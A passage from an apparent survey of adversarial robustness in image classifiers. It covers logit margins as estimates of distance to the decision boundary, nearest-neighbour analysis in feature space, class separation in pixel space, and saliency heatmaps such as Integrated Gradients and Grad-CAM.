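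Two images can have the same logit margin of 0.8 but different estimated distances to the decision boundary. If the absolute values of the gradient add up to 100 on the first image, its estimated distance is 0.008, or about 2/255. If they add up to 20 on the second, the estimate is 0.04, or about 10/255. By this estimate, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can reach the boundary only from the first image, which has the steeper gradient.

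The formula applies to any layer, and it is exact at the last hidden layer because the lead is linear in that layer's features. In pixel space, it assumes that the gradient stays the same up to the boundary. The true margin is smaller than the estimate if the lead falls faster further out, and larger if the lead falls more slowly.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, measured the error in the estimated distance to the boundary for a 12-layer network that told ships from planes in CIFAR-10. They used optimisation software to find the closest boundary point to each image and compared its distance with the estimate. The estimate was too small by a factor of about 2 for images within 0.01 of the boundary, and by a factor of sometimes 20 or more for images farther away. Unusually, the network's input was 200 numbers summarising each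 image instead of the pixels, so the size of the error may not carry over to other models.

The gradient predicted the direction to the boundary better than the distance. When Yousefzadeh and O'Leary followed it until the label changed, they reached the boundary at an average of 1.06 times the shortest distance, although for 7% of the images the path left the range of valid pictures before reaching the boundary. One can also recompute the estimate after each step, as the minimum-change attack DeepFool does.

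### Margin consistency

Telling vulnerable images from resistant ones does not require exact distances. A quantity that puts the images in the right order is enough, and Ngnawé and colleagues asked when the logit margin does so. They call a model margin-consistent if, for every pair of images x₁ and x₂,

d_in(x₁) ≤ d_in(x₂) exactly when d_out(x₁) ≤ d_out(x₂),

where d_in is the input margin and d_out the logit margin.

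They prove that a model is margin-consistent if and only if, for every budget ε and every finite set of images, some threshold λ on the logit margin separates the vulnerable images from the rest without error.

To prove that consistency is enough, let λ be the logit margin of the vulnerable image with the largest input margin. Every other vulnerable image has an input margin no larger than that image's, so by consistency its logit margin is at most λ. Every image that is not vulnerable has a larger input margin, so its logit margin is above λ.

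To prove that consistency is necessary, suppose the input margin and the logit margin rank two images in opposite orders. Image A has an input margin of 0.05 and a logit margin of 1, while image B has an input margin of 0.02 and a logit margin of 3. With a budget of 0.02, only B is vulnerable, but any logit-margin threshold high enough to flag B also flags A.

The theorem nearly restates the definition, because separating the images correctly at every budget amounts to ordering them correctly. No real network satisfies the definition perfectly, so it is useful to measure how close a trained model comes.

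### How well the logit margin ranks images

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 19 robust classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and 13 trained on CIFAR-100. Most came from RobustBench, a public collection, and they trained the rest themselves. The architectures ranged from ResNet-18 to wide ResNets and vision transformers. They estimated input margins in the ℓ∞ norm by running FAB, a minimum-change attack, on all 10,000 test images. As a check, they compared the share of correctly classified images with margins above 8/255 with the models' accuracy under AutoAttack at that budget. The two differed on average by 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100. This supports the estimates overall but cannot confirm the margin of any particular image.

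They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of image pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.82 means that the logit margin orders 91% of pairs correctly, and a τ of 0.28 means that it orders 64% correctly.

They measured detection at a fixed budget with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the probability, in percent, that a randomly chosen vulnerable image has a lower logit margin than a randomly chosen resistant one, so chance level is 50. AUROC does not rise merely because most images are vulnerable, unlike the F1 score that Raina and Gales used for their detectors. It is less strict than τ because it ignores the order of two images that are both vulnerable or both resistant at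 that budget.

The false-alarm rate in the table is the share of resistant images that fall below a threshold set high enough to catch 95% of the vulnerable ones. The ImageNet results come from 1,000 images.

| Dataset and norm | Models | Budget | Kendall's τ | AUROC | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 19 | 8/255 | 0.28–0.82 | 67.5–97.9 | 13.3–83.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 13 | 8/255 | 0.74–0.85 | 94.4–98.0 | 12.4–30.4% |
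| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 5 | 4/255 | 0.63–0.78 | 91.0–96.3 | 24.9–36.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.66–0.80 | 95.6–99.0 | 5.5–21.9% |

The lowest values in the first row come from two models. On the other 17, τ was at least 0.68 and AUROC at least 92.9. Even on these, catching nearly all the vulnerable images meant also flagging between an eighth and a third of the resistant ones, so the logit margin is better suited to ranking images than to declaring any one of them resistant.

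The ranking can also be used to estimate a model's accuracy under attack without attacking most of the test images. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked 500 random images to find a suitable threshold, then calculated the share of the 10,000 test images that the model classified correctly with logit margins above that threshold. For the models with strong margin consistency, this share was close to the accuracy under attack that RobustBench reports.

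### Two models where the ranking failed

The exceptions are two wide ResNets labelled DI0 and XU80, with τ values of 0.28 and 0.43. On each model, a threshold that caught 95% of the vulnerable images also flagged more than 82% of the resistant ones. Weak robustness does not explain these results, because XU80 kept 63.9% accuracy under attack, the third-highest of the 19 models, and τ did not depend on robust accuracy across all the models.

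Using the exact feature-space margin instead of the logit margin raised τ only to 0.32 on DI0 and 0.45 on XU80, so that approximation did not cause the low values either. The order of the images by margin must therefore have changed between pixel space and feature space. Both models were trained with methods designed to enlarge input margins directly, which may have contributed, although Ngnawé and colleagues did not test this. The ℓ2 counterpart of DI0 had a τ of 0.66, so the training method cannot be the whole explanation.

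The feature vectors of both models still contained much of the missing information. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network with five layers of 512 units to predict the estimated input margin from the feature vector, using 5,000 training images, of which they held back 1,000 for validation. They call the network's output a pseudo-margin. Using the pseudo-margin raised τ from 0.28 to 0.57 and AUROC from 67.5 to 88.5 on DI0. On XU80, it raised τ from 0.43 to 0.62 and AUROC from 83.3 to 93.7, and lowered the false-alarm rate from 83% to 33%.

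A low τ thus means that distance to the flat boundary summarizes the feature vector poorly, though the vector itself may still be informative. But the pseudo-margin, like Raina and Gales's detectors, gives no readable reason for its output, whereas a small feature-space margin at least shows which class is the rival and how large the gap is.

### Why the order might survive

Lipschitz continuity does not guarantee margin consistency. Suppose the logit margin can never exceed 100 times the input margin. An image with an input margin of 0.02 and a logit margin of 1.5 satisfies this bound, and so does one with an input margin of 0.04 and a logit margin of 1.0. The bound limits how fast the logit margin can shrink as an image moves toward the decision boundary, but the margin can shrink more slowly for some images than for others, so the image closer to the boundary can have the larger logit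 margin.

Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that h behaves locally like an isometry, a map that preserves distances up to a constant factor, at least in the directions that lead straight to the boundary. If the factor is the same for every image, the closest boundary point in pixel space corresponds to the closest one in feature space, and ranking the images by distance to the boundary gives the same order in both spaces. As evidence, they found that the distance between the feature vectors of an image and its closest adversarial example correlated with both the input margin and the logit margin. The correlations fit the hypothesis, but they do not show that h stretches distances equally around different images.

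The first-order estimate divides an image's lead by its rate of change. A high τ means that leads alone order most pairs of images correctly, which suggests that differences in the rate of change seldom reverse the order. On most of these robust models, then, vulnerable images are mainly those on which the model was already close to choosing another class. This is only a partial explanation, because the distance does not show what in the image kept the lead small.

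Prolonged training could remove all the information about vulnerability. When training continues after a network fits its training data perfectly, the feature vectors of each class tend to converge on a single point, an effect called neural collapse. If the collapse were complete, all images of a class would have the same logit margin regardless of their input margins. In practice it is never complete, and Ngnawé and colleagues argue that the small remaining deviations from the class average contain the information.

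Their results concern test images that no attacker has altered. The adversarial examples from their margin estimates had logit margins well below the detection thresholds, but a minimum-change attack stops just past the boundary, where the margin is bound to be small. An attack that continues past that point can produce a confident error. Kalita and Singh found that under PGD with a budget of 2/255, attacked images tended to receive higher confidence than clean ones, so the highest class probability distinguished the two with an AUROC of 37, worse than chance.

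### Evidence from later work and from standard models

In *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the term "margin consistency" for a different measurement. They trained networks to recognise five tumour growth patterns from 143 lung-cancer slides, and report Kendall correlations between feature-space margins and logit margins of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation. Both margins are computed from the same scores and differ only in the weight norms, so the correlations test whether the logit margin can replace the feature-space margin. The researchers report no adversarial attacks, so their results do not show whether either margin ranks slides by vulnerability.

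It is also unclear whether margin consistency extends to standard models, which Ngnawé and colleagues left out. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a conventional network's boundary as close to almost every input image, but margin consistency could still be tested at the smaller budgets that Paiton and colleagues used.

The closest evidence is about confidence, which is related to the logit margin. *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning* (Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot, 2019) ranked images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by the size of the smallest successful attack and by the average confidence of a group of models. The two rankings were correlated on all four datasets. On ImageNet, confidence and agreement between the models were the measures most closely related to attack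 size. On MNIST, most images received a probability of 0.999 or higher, which left little room to rank them by confidence.

Images of the digit 1 in MNIST were a clear exception, with extremely high confidence but small adversarial distances. This fits the earlier finding of Papernot and colleagues that 1 is among the easiest digits to convert into others, and it is what one would expect where a large lead disappears quickly. This exception and the moderate correlations that Ozbulak and colleagues found on ImageNet suggest that the lead is informative on standard models but less dependable than on most robust ones. None of these studies reports Kendall's τ between logit margins and input margins on a standard model, so their results cannot be compared directly with the table.

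Other work on ordinary networks indicates that distances in hidden layers and in pixel space can behave differently. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* used average margins to rank networks by how well they perform on new data. Over eight sets of networks, the average rank correlation was 0.46 for margins in the first hidden layer and 0.21 for margins in pixel space. Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, suggest that almost every training image has a boundary nearby, but usually in a direction that is useless for recognising the class. For example, an attack on an MNIST image may alter border pixels that are black in every training image. These results compare networks using an early layer, so they do not measure how well distance in the last layer ranks individual images.

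For mild, unoptimised changes, the logit margin can give a guarantee even on standard models. Kalita and Singh applied small rotations, blur, noise and similar changes to a calibration set of unlabelled images and recorded the largest shift in each image's scores, multiplied by √2. They then chose a threshold that only a small share of these values, say 5%, exceeded. By the inequality above, the chance that a new image has a logit margin over the threshold and still changes its label is at most 5%, provided it comes from the same source as the calibration images. The bound held in all 84 runs. It does not extend to adversarial changes, because an attacker searches for changes that shift the scores more than those used in calibration.

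## Comparing an input with its neighbours in feature space

A person can look at the training examples whose feature vectors are most similar to an image's, to see what the image has in common with the rival class. The distance to the decision boundary is a single number and does not show this. If most of the nearest neighbours of a cat picture are dogs, the network represents that picture much as it represents dogs, and one might expect a small change to the picture to change its label to "dog".

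### Layer, metric and reference set

The procedure first runs every training image through the network and stores one layer's activations with the image's label. It then runs the image under study through the same network, finds the k stored vectors closest to that image's activations, and reads their labels. A faster version averages the stored vectors of each class into a class centre and compares the image with those centres, which for CIFAR-10 means ten comparisons instead of 50,000.

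Comparing an input with its nearest examples can give a different result from comparing it with class centres, and the result can also depend on k, the number of neighbours used. In a simple example where feature vectors are single numbers, the image under study is at 0. Class B has examples at 1, 9 and 11, so its centre is at 7. Class C has examples at −4, −5 and −6, so its centre is at −5. The nearest example belongs to B, but C has the nearest centre and two of the three nearest examples. These differences can arise because the distance to a centre doesn't account for how widely the class is spread, and because a single neighbour may be atypical of its class.

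The choice of layer determines what kind of similarity the distance measures. Layers near the input respond mostly to colours, edges and textures, so neighbours there may share little more than a green background. Later layers group images by class. Distances cannot be compared across layers, because layers differ in scale and in their number of activations. Most studies therefore report the neighbours' labels, which are comparable across layers.

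The usual metrics are straight-line (ℓ2) distance and cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. For an image with feature vector (1, 1), a neighbour at (1, 0) is closer in straight-line distance than one at (4, 4), but the one at (4, 4) is closer by cosine similarity because it points in the same direction as the image. In the last hidden layer, doubling the length of a feature vector doubles the lead of the top class, apart from the constants bₖ. Cosine similarity does not depend on length, so it leaves out information that affects the margin.

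In the last hidden layer, a straight line from an image's feature vector to any vector that the model labels differently must cross a decision boundary. The nearest neighbour that the model labels differently is therefore at least as far away as the nearest point on the boundary. It may be much farther, because the boundary can run through a region that contains no training examples.

An input's neighbours can suggest why a network classified it as it did, but they do not confirm the explanation. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) looked at a photograph of Barack Obama with a football that a well-known classifier had labelled "basketball". When they cropped out the ball, the label changed to "racket", and the nearest training examples in that class were tennis players on green lawns, dressed in white and with one hand in the air. The photograph shared all of these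 properties, and the neighbours do not show which ones the network used, though the cropping did show that the ball mattered.

### What two-dimensional maps do to distance

Researchers often display feature vectors as dots on a page with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar points together. It first converts the distance between points i and j into a similarity,

p(j | i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²),

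where the sum covers every point k other than i. It then arranges the dots so that their similarities on the page match these as well as possible.

The exponential makes t-SNE almost insensitive to differences between long distances. With σᵢ = 1, the numerator is 0.61 for a distance of 1, but practically zero for distances of 5 (about 0.000004) and 10 (far smaller still), so the map need not place one cluster twice as far away as the other. The width σᵢ also varies from point to point, so the same distance can count as short in a sparse region and long in a dense one. A flat page also has too few dimensions to preserve every distance. Ten class centres can all be equally far from one another in nine dimensions, but at most three points can be on a page.

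In *Adversarial Example in Remote Sensing Image Recognition*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) studied attacks on aerial photographs in 21 classes. For several attacked images, they found that the wrong labels were mostly among the five classes whose centres were nearest. But they measured those distances on a t-SNE map, so the five classes may not be the nearest in the network's own feature space.

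It is safer to use a map to form a guess and then to check the guess on the full vectors. Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš (2022), in *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks*, did this after a similar method, UMAP, had drawn adversarial examples and ordinary test images on top of each other. For each point, they computed

−log( Σ exp(−d²/T) over points of its own group / Σ exp(−d²/T) over all other points ),

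where d is the distance to the other point, T is an adjustable scale, and the two groups are manipulated and ordinary images. The average is high when the groups are mixed. On two MNIST networks it confirmed the map: adversarial examples were mixed in with the test images and began to separate only towards the last layers. Noise patterns that the networks labelled as digits with at least 95% confidence lay well apart from both. The calculation was too unstable for a CIFAR-10 network, so there the map remains unchecked.

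### How neighbours' labels change from layer to layer

An attacked picture of a panda still looks like a panda, and near the input its neighbours should mostly be pandas. By the output, the network has labelled it as something else. Papernot and McDaniel used nearest neighbours to find out where the change happens, and turned the answer into a classifier, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors. At every layer, it finds the 75 training examples with the highest cosine similarity to the image. For each candidate label j, it then counts the neighbours that disagree:

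α(x, j) = Σ over layers of the number of neighbours whose label is not j.

To judge whether a count is high, the method compares it with the counts for several hundred labelled images held out of training. The support for label j is the share of these held-out images whose count for their true label is at least α(x, j). For example, in a network with four layers, an image has 300 neighbours. If 240 of them are pandas, the count for "panda" is the remaining 60, and if 30% of the held-out images have counts of 60 or more, the support for "panda" is 0.30. The method predicts the label with the most support, and that support is called the credibility.

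Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on small convolutional networks for MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and GTSRB (traffic signs in 43 classes). The table gives accuracy on attacked images, first for the network alone and then for the neighbour-based prediction. The iterative attack is closely related to PGD. The ℓ∞ budgets for the one-step and iterative attacks were 0.25 on MNIST, 0.05 on SVHN and 0.1 on GTSRB.

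| Attack | MNIST | SVHN | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 27.1% → 54.9% | 9.3% → 28.6% | 12.3% → 22.3% |
| Iterative | 0.7% → 16.8% | 4.7% → 17.9% | 6.5% → 13.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.7% → 94.4% | 4.7% → 80.5% | 3.0% → 74.5% |

Where the second figure is higher, the neighbours in some layers still had the correct label even though the network's output was wrong. This happened with most images altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack but with few altered by the iterative attack. When the neighbour-based prediction was wrong, its credibility was usually still below 0.5, whereas the network's probability for the wrong class was often above 0.9 under the one-step and iterative attacks. In the early layers, attacked traffic-sign images also had neighbours from more classes than clean ones did. Attackers who know that a detector checks an image's neighbours can often evade it.

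In *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation*, Asadi, Sarfi and colleagues (2019) classified MNIST images using features from single layers of VGG16, a 16-layer network. They gave each image the label of its nearest neighbour among 200 training examples per class. For clean images, the label was correct 95.5% of the time in layer 4 and 96.8% in layer 13. After the one-step attack with a budget of 0.3, it was correct 69.2% of the time in layer 4, 44.5% in layer 7, 26.4% in layer 10 and 23.3% in layer 13. The network itself classified 19.9% of these attacked images correctly, so nearly all of the loss in accuracy had occurred by layer 13. PGD with the same budget reduced accuracy over fewer layers, to 18.5% by layer 7 and 4.8% by layer 13.

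#### Differences between norms

Pócoš and colleagues compared attacks under the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, where ℓ0 counts the changed pixels. They made about 12,000 adversarial examples for each of three standard networks: a fully connected network and a convolutional network for MNIST, and a deeper convolutional network for CIFAR-10 with 87.2% accuracy. When an attack had made a network classify a 4 as a 9, for example, they searched for neighbours only among training examples of 4s and 9s and recorded the share that were 4s.

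In the first layers, most neighbours came from the correct class under every attack. Under PGD, the ℓ∞ attack, most came from the wrong class in later layers. In the fully connected network and the CIFAR-10 network, almost all neighbours came from the wrong class after several layers. In the convolutional MNIST network, the reversal happened only at the end. The ℓ0 examples finished with slightly more neighbours from the wrong class. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 examples often still had more neighbours from the correct class near the last hidden layer, even though the network mislabelled them.

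A further measurement gave similar results. Pócoš and colleagues found the weighted average of neighbouring training vectors that came closest to the attacked image's vector, applied the same weights to the training images, and measured how far the resulting blend was from each of the two classes in pixel space. This makes distances comparable across layers. The blends moved towards the wrong class as the image passed through the network, and PGD moved them most. The movement was gradual in the fully connected network and happened mostly in the last few hidden layers of the other two.

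The norm itself probably does not cause these differences. The ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks make a small change that is just enough to alter the label, while PGD raises the loss as far as its budget allows. On CIFAR-10, the PGD changes had an average ℓ2 length of 1.46, compared with 0.21 for the ℓ2 attack. An image that stops just past the boundary will stay close to its original class. Papernot and McDaniel's Carlini–Wagner results fit this explanation, since that attack also minimises the change. Running each attack once with a minimum-change rule and once with a fixed budget would separate the effect of the norm from that of the stopping rule.

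The ℓ1 and ℓ2 results also show a weakness in using neighbours to measure vulnerability. If an image can be on the wrong side of the boundary and still have mostly correct neighbours, then correct neighbours do not indicate that an unaltered image is far from the boundary.

### Which wrong class an attack reaches

An image's proximity to other classes in feature space may predict which class an attack will move it to better than it predicts whether the attack will succeed. Pócoš and colleagues found that unaltered MNIST images were on average closer to the class that an attack later reached than to the other wrong classes.

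Pan, Ahmed and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, tried to predict the wrong class from distances between whole classes. They compared four measures: the distance between class centres on a t-SNE map, the straight-line distance between centres in the full space, that straight-line distance adjusted for the angle between the centres, and a "hopping" distance. To compute the hopping distance, they linked each example to its nearest neighbours and counted the links on the shortest path to an example in the other class. The hopping distance narrowed down the possible wrong classes the most.

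They then gave each wrong class a weight that fell with its distance from the original class, added the weights over all original classes, and picked the four classes with the highest totals. On CIFAR-10, these predictions were 99.9% accurate for a ResNet-32 and 94.4% accurate for a simpler network. Accuracy was 64.8% on Fashion-MNIST and 55.3% on MNIST. If errors were spread evenly, any four of the ten classes would receive 40% of them, so the MNIST result is modestly better than chance.

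The CIFAR-10 figures are weaker evidence for proximity than they seem. The four classes are the same for every image, so a high score shows that errors are concentrated in a few classes, not that each image is misclassified as the class nearest to it. Pan and colleagues also define their "feature space" as the space of the model's inputs, so the distances may describe pixels rather than activations. They used only the one-step attack, which can overshoot. In one of their examples, a frog was classified as a deer at a perturbation budget of 0.1 and as a frog again at 0.2.

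Errors can pile up in one class for reasons other than closeness to each original class. Medi, Grabinski and Keuper (2024), in *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis*, studied robust CIFAR-10 models with six architectures, and for each class c calculated

(images of other classes labelled c) / (all mislabelled images).

If the scores were spread evenly, every class would have 0.1. "Cat" and "airplane" had comparatively high scores on clean images, and PGD with a budget of 8/255 caused a large share of the images from other classes to be labelled "cat". Deer images were mislabelled most often under attack, but "deer" was a harder label for an attacker to produce. Medi and colleagues used PGD with a budget of only 2/255 to push a ResNet-50 towards a chosen class, and the attack succeeded more often for "cat" than for "deer". In Chen and colleagues' aerial photographs, most wrong labels were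 "beach".

Medi and colleagues suggest that pictures of cats vary so much that the region labelled "cat" borders those of almost all other classes. They did not measure the region, so this is a conjecture. If they are right, proximity still matters, but the relevant distance is to the edge of the cat region, which distance to the class centre would not capture. It would be useful to check whether any distance-based prediction does better than guessing "cat" every time.

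The distance from the centre of the cat class to the centre of the dog class is the same for every picture of a cat, so it cannot explain why an attack can get one cat picture classified as a dog more easily than another. Explaining that requires measuring distances for each unaltered image and comparing them with that image's input margin.

### How far apart classes are in pixel space

Images may be vulnerable because those of different classes are too similar. If a cat image and a dog image differed by less than twice the perturbation budget, an attacker could turn either one into the same picture, so no classifier could be robust on both. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked this in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* by finding, for each image, the closest training image with a different label, using ℓ∞ distance on pixel values from 0 to 1. One of their datasets, Restricted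 ImageNet, merges a selection of ImageNet classes into broader ones such as "dog" and "bird".

| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Typical attack budget | Training distance divided by budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 | 36 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
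| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 | 3.0 |

All of the distances are more than twice the budget, except for a few images. Yang and colleagues had to set aside three of the 73,257 training images in SVHN, including a duplicate with conflicting labels, and Restricted ImageNet had a few similar cases.

They also proved that separated classes can be classified both accurately and robustly. Suppose images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and a classifier gives each input the class of the closest image. If an image of a cat is changed by less than r, it is still less than r from the cat class and more than r from every other class, so its label stays the same. For the CIFAR-10 training images, 2r is 0.212, so r is 0.106, more than three times the usual perturbation limit of 8/255.

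A standard CIFAR-10 network therefore fails on almost every image at 8/255 because it has put its boundary much closer to the images than the data require, not because the images are close to other classes in pixel space. However, the proof does not provide a usable alternative, because it relies on the distance to every possible image of a class. A real system has only a sample, and the closest training image in pixel space is a poor guide to the label of a new photograph. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods, which either let the scores change too quickly around the data or generalise badly to new images.

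The ℓ∞ norm also makes the images seem less alike than they are. Two photographs that are identical except for one pixel, black in one and white in the other, have an ℓ∞ distance of 1, the largest possible. The measurements show whether an ℓ∞ attacker could turn one existing image into another, but they reveal little about which images look alike. They also do not show whether the images with the closest neighbours in pixel space are the most vulnerable, because the argument uses only the smallest distance in each dataset.

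### Different pictures with the same feature vector

If pixel distances do not account for vulnerability, distances inside the network might. The difficulty is that in a standard model an attacker can move an image's feature vector almost anywhere. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, started from a source image xₛ and an unrelated guide image x_g and searched for the image x that minimises

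‖h(x) − h(x_g)‖₂², subject to ‖x − xₛ‖∞ < δ,

where h gives the activations of a chosen layer. The attack makes no use of class labels. It only asks for a picture that looks like the source and has the feature vector of the guide.

Most of the tests represented each image as a vector of the 4,096 activations in the last hidden layer of Caffenet, an early ImageNet network similar to AlexNet. With δ at 10/255, the search reduced the distance between the altered image's vector and the guide's to an average of 12% of its original value. With δ at 5/255, the average was 32%, and the search removed at least a fifth of the distance in 99.9% of more than 20,000 pairs of images. In a sample of 100 pairs at 10/255, the network gave none of the altered images the source's label and gave 95 of them the guide's.

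In 71% of pairs on Caffenet and 87% on GoogLeNet, the altered image also had the same three nearest neighbours as the guide. In one example, a picture of a car has nearly the same activations as a picture of a dog, so anyone who looked up the car's neighbours would find dogs. Sabour and colleagues also found, using two statistical tests, that such vectors fit in among those of natural images.

The search removed less of the distance at an earlier layer. When Sabour and colleagues aimed at the second convolutional layer instead of the last hidden one, 66% of the distance remained at 10/255. Training seems to matter less. In an untrained network with random weights, the search left 26% of the distance at the last hidden layer, and with random orthogonal weights it left 12%, the same as in the trained network. The structure of deep networks may therefore be part of the cause. The linear theory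 of Goodfellow and colleagues explains these images less well. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with a linear approximation around the source, the search removed at most about a fifth of the distance.

With handwritten digits and low-resolution pictures, the method sometimes needed changes so large that traces of the guide became visible. The effect is not limited to neural networks. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) cites earlier work that made any two images nearly identical under SIFT, a hand-designed way of describing image patches. It adds that such matches need adversarial noise that is very unlikely to occur in natural images. The neighbours of an unaltered photograph may therefore still resemble it, even on a model where an attacker could alter the photograph to give it any neighbours.

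These results are a serious problem for the claim that proximity explains vulnerability on standard models. The source and guide images were paired at random, not by similarity, and a perturbation limit of 10/255 was nearly always enough to bring them together in feature space. Because an attack at this limit can cross almost any distance, the starting distance cannot determine whether it succeeds. Starting distance could still matter at much smaller limits, where some images on standard models resist attack and others do not.

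#### What changes in robust models

*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) applies the same kind of search to two ResNet-50 networks, one standard and one adversarially trained in the ℓ2 norm. Most of the published results are for Restricted ImageNet, and those for the full ImageNet were nearly identical. Ilyas and colleagues used feature matching to build training sets.

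On the standard network, the altered image matched the target's feature vector but still looked like the source. On the robust network, the search produced an image that looked like the target, though not an exact copy, whichever source image it started from. This happened even when the target came from a class the network had never been trained on.

Engstrom and colleagues then limited how far the image could move from the source. The standard network's feature vector came close to the target's after a small change, but the robust network's did so only when the limit was much larger than the budget used in training. This rules out the simplest explanation, that adversarial training only keeps the feature vector stable within that budget and changes nothing beyond it. Even when the limit was too tight for a match, visible parts of the target began to appear in the image.

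On a robust model, two images with nearly the same feature vector usually share visible content, so a list of nearest neighbours is better evidence of what the network responds to than on a non-robust model. This fits the finding of Ngnawé and colleagues that distances in the feature space of most robust models rank images roughly by vulnerability. But they measured distances to the boundary, while Engstrom and colleagues measured how hard it is to imitate another image. An attacker only has to cross the boundary, which usually takes a much smaller change than reproducing the feature vector of a particular image.

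## Making heatmaps before and after an attack

Distances in feature space can show that a model places an image close to another class, but not which part of the image is responsible. Heatmaps are supposed to show that part. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, define a heatmap by an input, a model and an output class. A successful attack changes both the input and the predicted class, so a difference between the heatmaps made before and after the attack can come from either change or both.

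### Sensitivity and contribution

The simplest heatmap is the plain gradient of a class score. Its value for pixel i is

∂fₖ/∂xᵢ,

the rate at which the score for class k rises as the pixel gets brighter. Software usually displays the absolute value, and for a colour picture the largest of the three channels. These values measure sensitivity, or what would change the score. The maps tend to be noisy and cluttered, as *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* notes.

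Gradient times input multiplies this rate by the pixel's own value:

xᵢ · ∂fₖ/∂xᵢ.

In a linear model the gradient is the weight wᵢ, so the product is the pixel's contribution to the score. The products for all the pixels, plus the constant b, add up to the score.

Sensitivity maps and contribution maps can highlight different pixels. Suppose that a classifier has two classes, that the first class's score exceeds the second's by 2x₁ − 10x₂, and that an image has x₁ = 0.9 and a black second pixel, x₂ = 0. The margin is 1.8, all from the first pixel. An ℓ∞ attacker can remove it with a budget of 0.15, because darkening the first pixel by that amount subtracts 0.3 and brightening the second subtracts 1.5. A contribution map leaves the second pixel blank, although changing that pixel produces five-sixths of the attack's effect.

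Vulnerability depends on how sensitive the model's output is to small changes in the input, whereas a contribution map shows how much each part of the image contributed to the decision. A contribution map that covers only the object therefore doesn't show that the image is safe. A sensitivity map is more closely related to the input margin, but only before software rescales it for display.

### Integrated Gradients and its baseline

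In a deep network, the gradient at the image itself can miss a contribution. Suppose a score rises with a pixel's brightness up to 0.5 and then stays flat. At a brightness of 0.9 the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input, yet turning the pixel black would remove everything it had added. Integrated Gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image u to the image x:

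IGᵢ = (xᵢ − uᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢF(u + α(x − u)) dα.

F is the output to be explained, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. The path from black to 0.9 includes the rising stretch, so the pixel gets its full credit. The method also satisfies completeness, which means the values it assigns to the pixels add up to F(x) − F(u).

Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, work out the integral for a model with a single layer, F(x) = H(w · x), where H is any smooth function:

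IGᵢ = [F(x) − F(u)] · wᵢ(xᵢ − uᵢ) / (w · (x − u)).

Each pixel receives a share of the total change in output proportional to its contribution to the change in the weighted sum. If H is linear and the baseline is black, the formula reduces to gradient times input.

The baseline determines what counts as an absent pixel. With a black baseline, xᵢ − uᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so a panda's black ears receive zero attribution even if the model depends heavily on them, and a white baseline has the same effect on its white fur. Bhusal and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, but many images meet that condition.

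*Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) uses an adversarial example as the baseline, to avoid choosing a baseline for each task. By completeness, the attribution values add up to the difference in output between the adversarial example and the original, so the map shows which of the attacker's changes had the most effect. The map explains only this attack, and a different attack on the same image could give a different map.

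### Grad-CAM and its resolution

Grad-CAM gives a value for each region instead of each pixel. It uses the last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of channels. Each channel is a small grid of activations that records how strongly the layer responds to some pattern at each position. The map for class t is

Hₜ = ReLU( Σ_q α_q · A_q ),

where A_q is channel q and α_q is the average, over all positions in the grid, of the gradient of the class score with respect to that channel. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which removes the regions that count against the class.

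In ResNet-50, the Grad-CAM grid for a 224-by-224 picture has 7 by 7 positions, one for every 32-by-32 block of pixels. Software smoothly enlarges the grid to the size of the picture, which makes it look more detailed than it is. Each activation also depends on pixels outside its own block. Grad-CAM can therefore show that the evidence for "panda" is mostly in the upper left of the picture, but not which pixels an attacker should change.

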